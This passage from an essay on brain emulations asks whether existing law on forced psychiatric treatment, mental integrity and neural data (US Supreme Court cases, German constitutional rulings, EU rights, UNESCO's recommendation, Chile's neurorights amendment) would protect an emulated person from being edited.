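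The right not to be altered has exceptions. If a scanning error had made a gentle woman violent, editing her would restore who she was, and her past conduct would be good evidence that she would want it. Altering an emulation might also be the lesser wrong if no prison could hold it, although the operators could still pause it while they looked for a better option.

### What existing law would imply

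No current law on forced treatment or brain data was written for emulations. To apply one, a court in most countries would first have to decide that an emulation is a person. Until then, the emulation would probably be somebody else's data, which the owner could edit much like any other file.

If courts did extend the existing rules, American law would protect Martin better than people might expect. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed a prison to give an inmate antipsychotic drugs against his will, but only if he had a serious mental illness and was dangerous to himself or others, and if the treatment was in his medical interest. Martin has no diagnosis, so his plan to kill Owen wouldn't be enough to justify altering him. The rule would let operators treat some dangerous emulations with schizophrenia, but it would leave most dangerous people unaltered, because severe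 mental illness accounts for only about 4 percent of violence.

*Sell v. United States* (2003) concerned a dentist whom prosecutors wanted to medicate so that he could stand trial for fraud. The court required, among other things, that less intrusive methods be unlikely to work. Software offers many methods less intrusive than editing, such as pausing an emulation or blocking its messages, so an operator who wanted to edit one would often fail this test.

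German law goes further. In 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state couldn't force treatment on a man in a secure psychiatric hospital to protect the public from the danger he might pose after release, because it could keep him there untreated instead. The German Ethics Council's *Benevolent Coercion* describes how lawmakers then had to reform the rules on coercion in psychiatry. If courts applied this reasoning to emulations, nobody could alter Martin for Owen's sake as long as an overseer could hold Martin securely. In 2021 the same court held that the state can't force treatment on a patient for his own good if he validly refused it in advance while able to decide, though it may still treat him to protect other people in the hospital. The person an emulation is copied from might use such a refusal to forbid later edits.

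Human rights law protects the mind in broader terms. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity", and the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and freedom of thought. Timo Istace, in *Protecting the mental realm*, advises finding out how much these rights cover before adding new ones. They may cover less than they seem to. *The Right to Personal Integrity* (2026) points out that international law still permits strip searches, mechanical restraints and capital punishment, despite the right to physical integrity.

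In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls on governments to protect mental integrity and freedom of thought, and to require free and informed consent. If it applied to emulations, it would rule out most of what OpenMind does to Emma. Informed consent normally includes a right to withdraw, but that right would be of little use to an edited emulation unless somebody had kept the unedited version.

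Chile has the most specific protection. In 2021 it amended its constitution so that the law must protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete the brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. An emulation consists almost entirely of information from a brain, so a court that interpreted the amendment broadly might forbid anyone to read or edit it without permission. But deletion, which protected Girardi's privacy, would kill Martin if nobody had another copy. The court would have to decide whether the data belonged to the man who was scanned or to his emulation.
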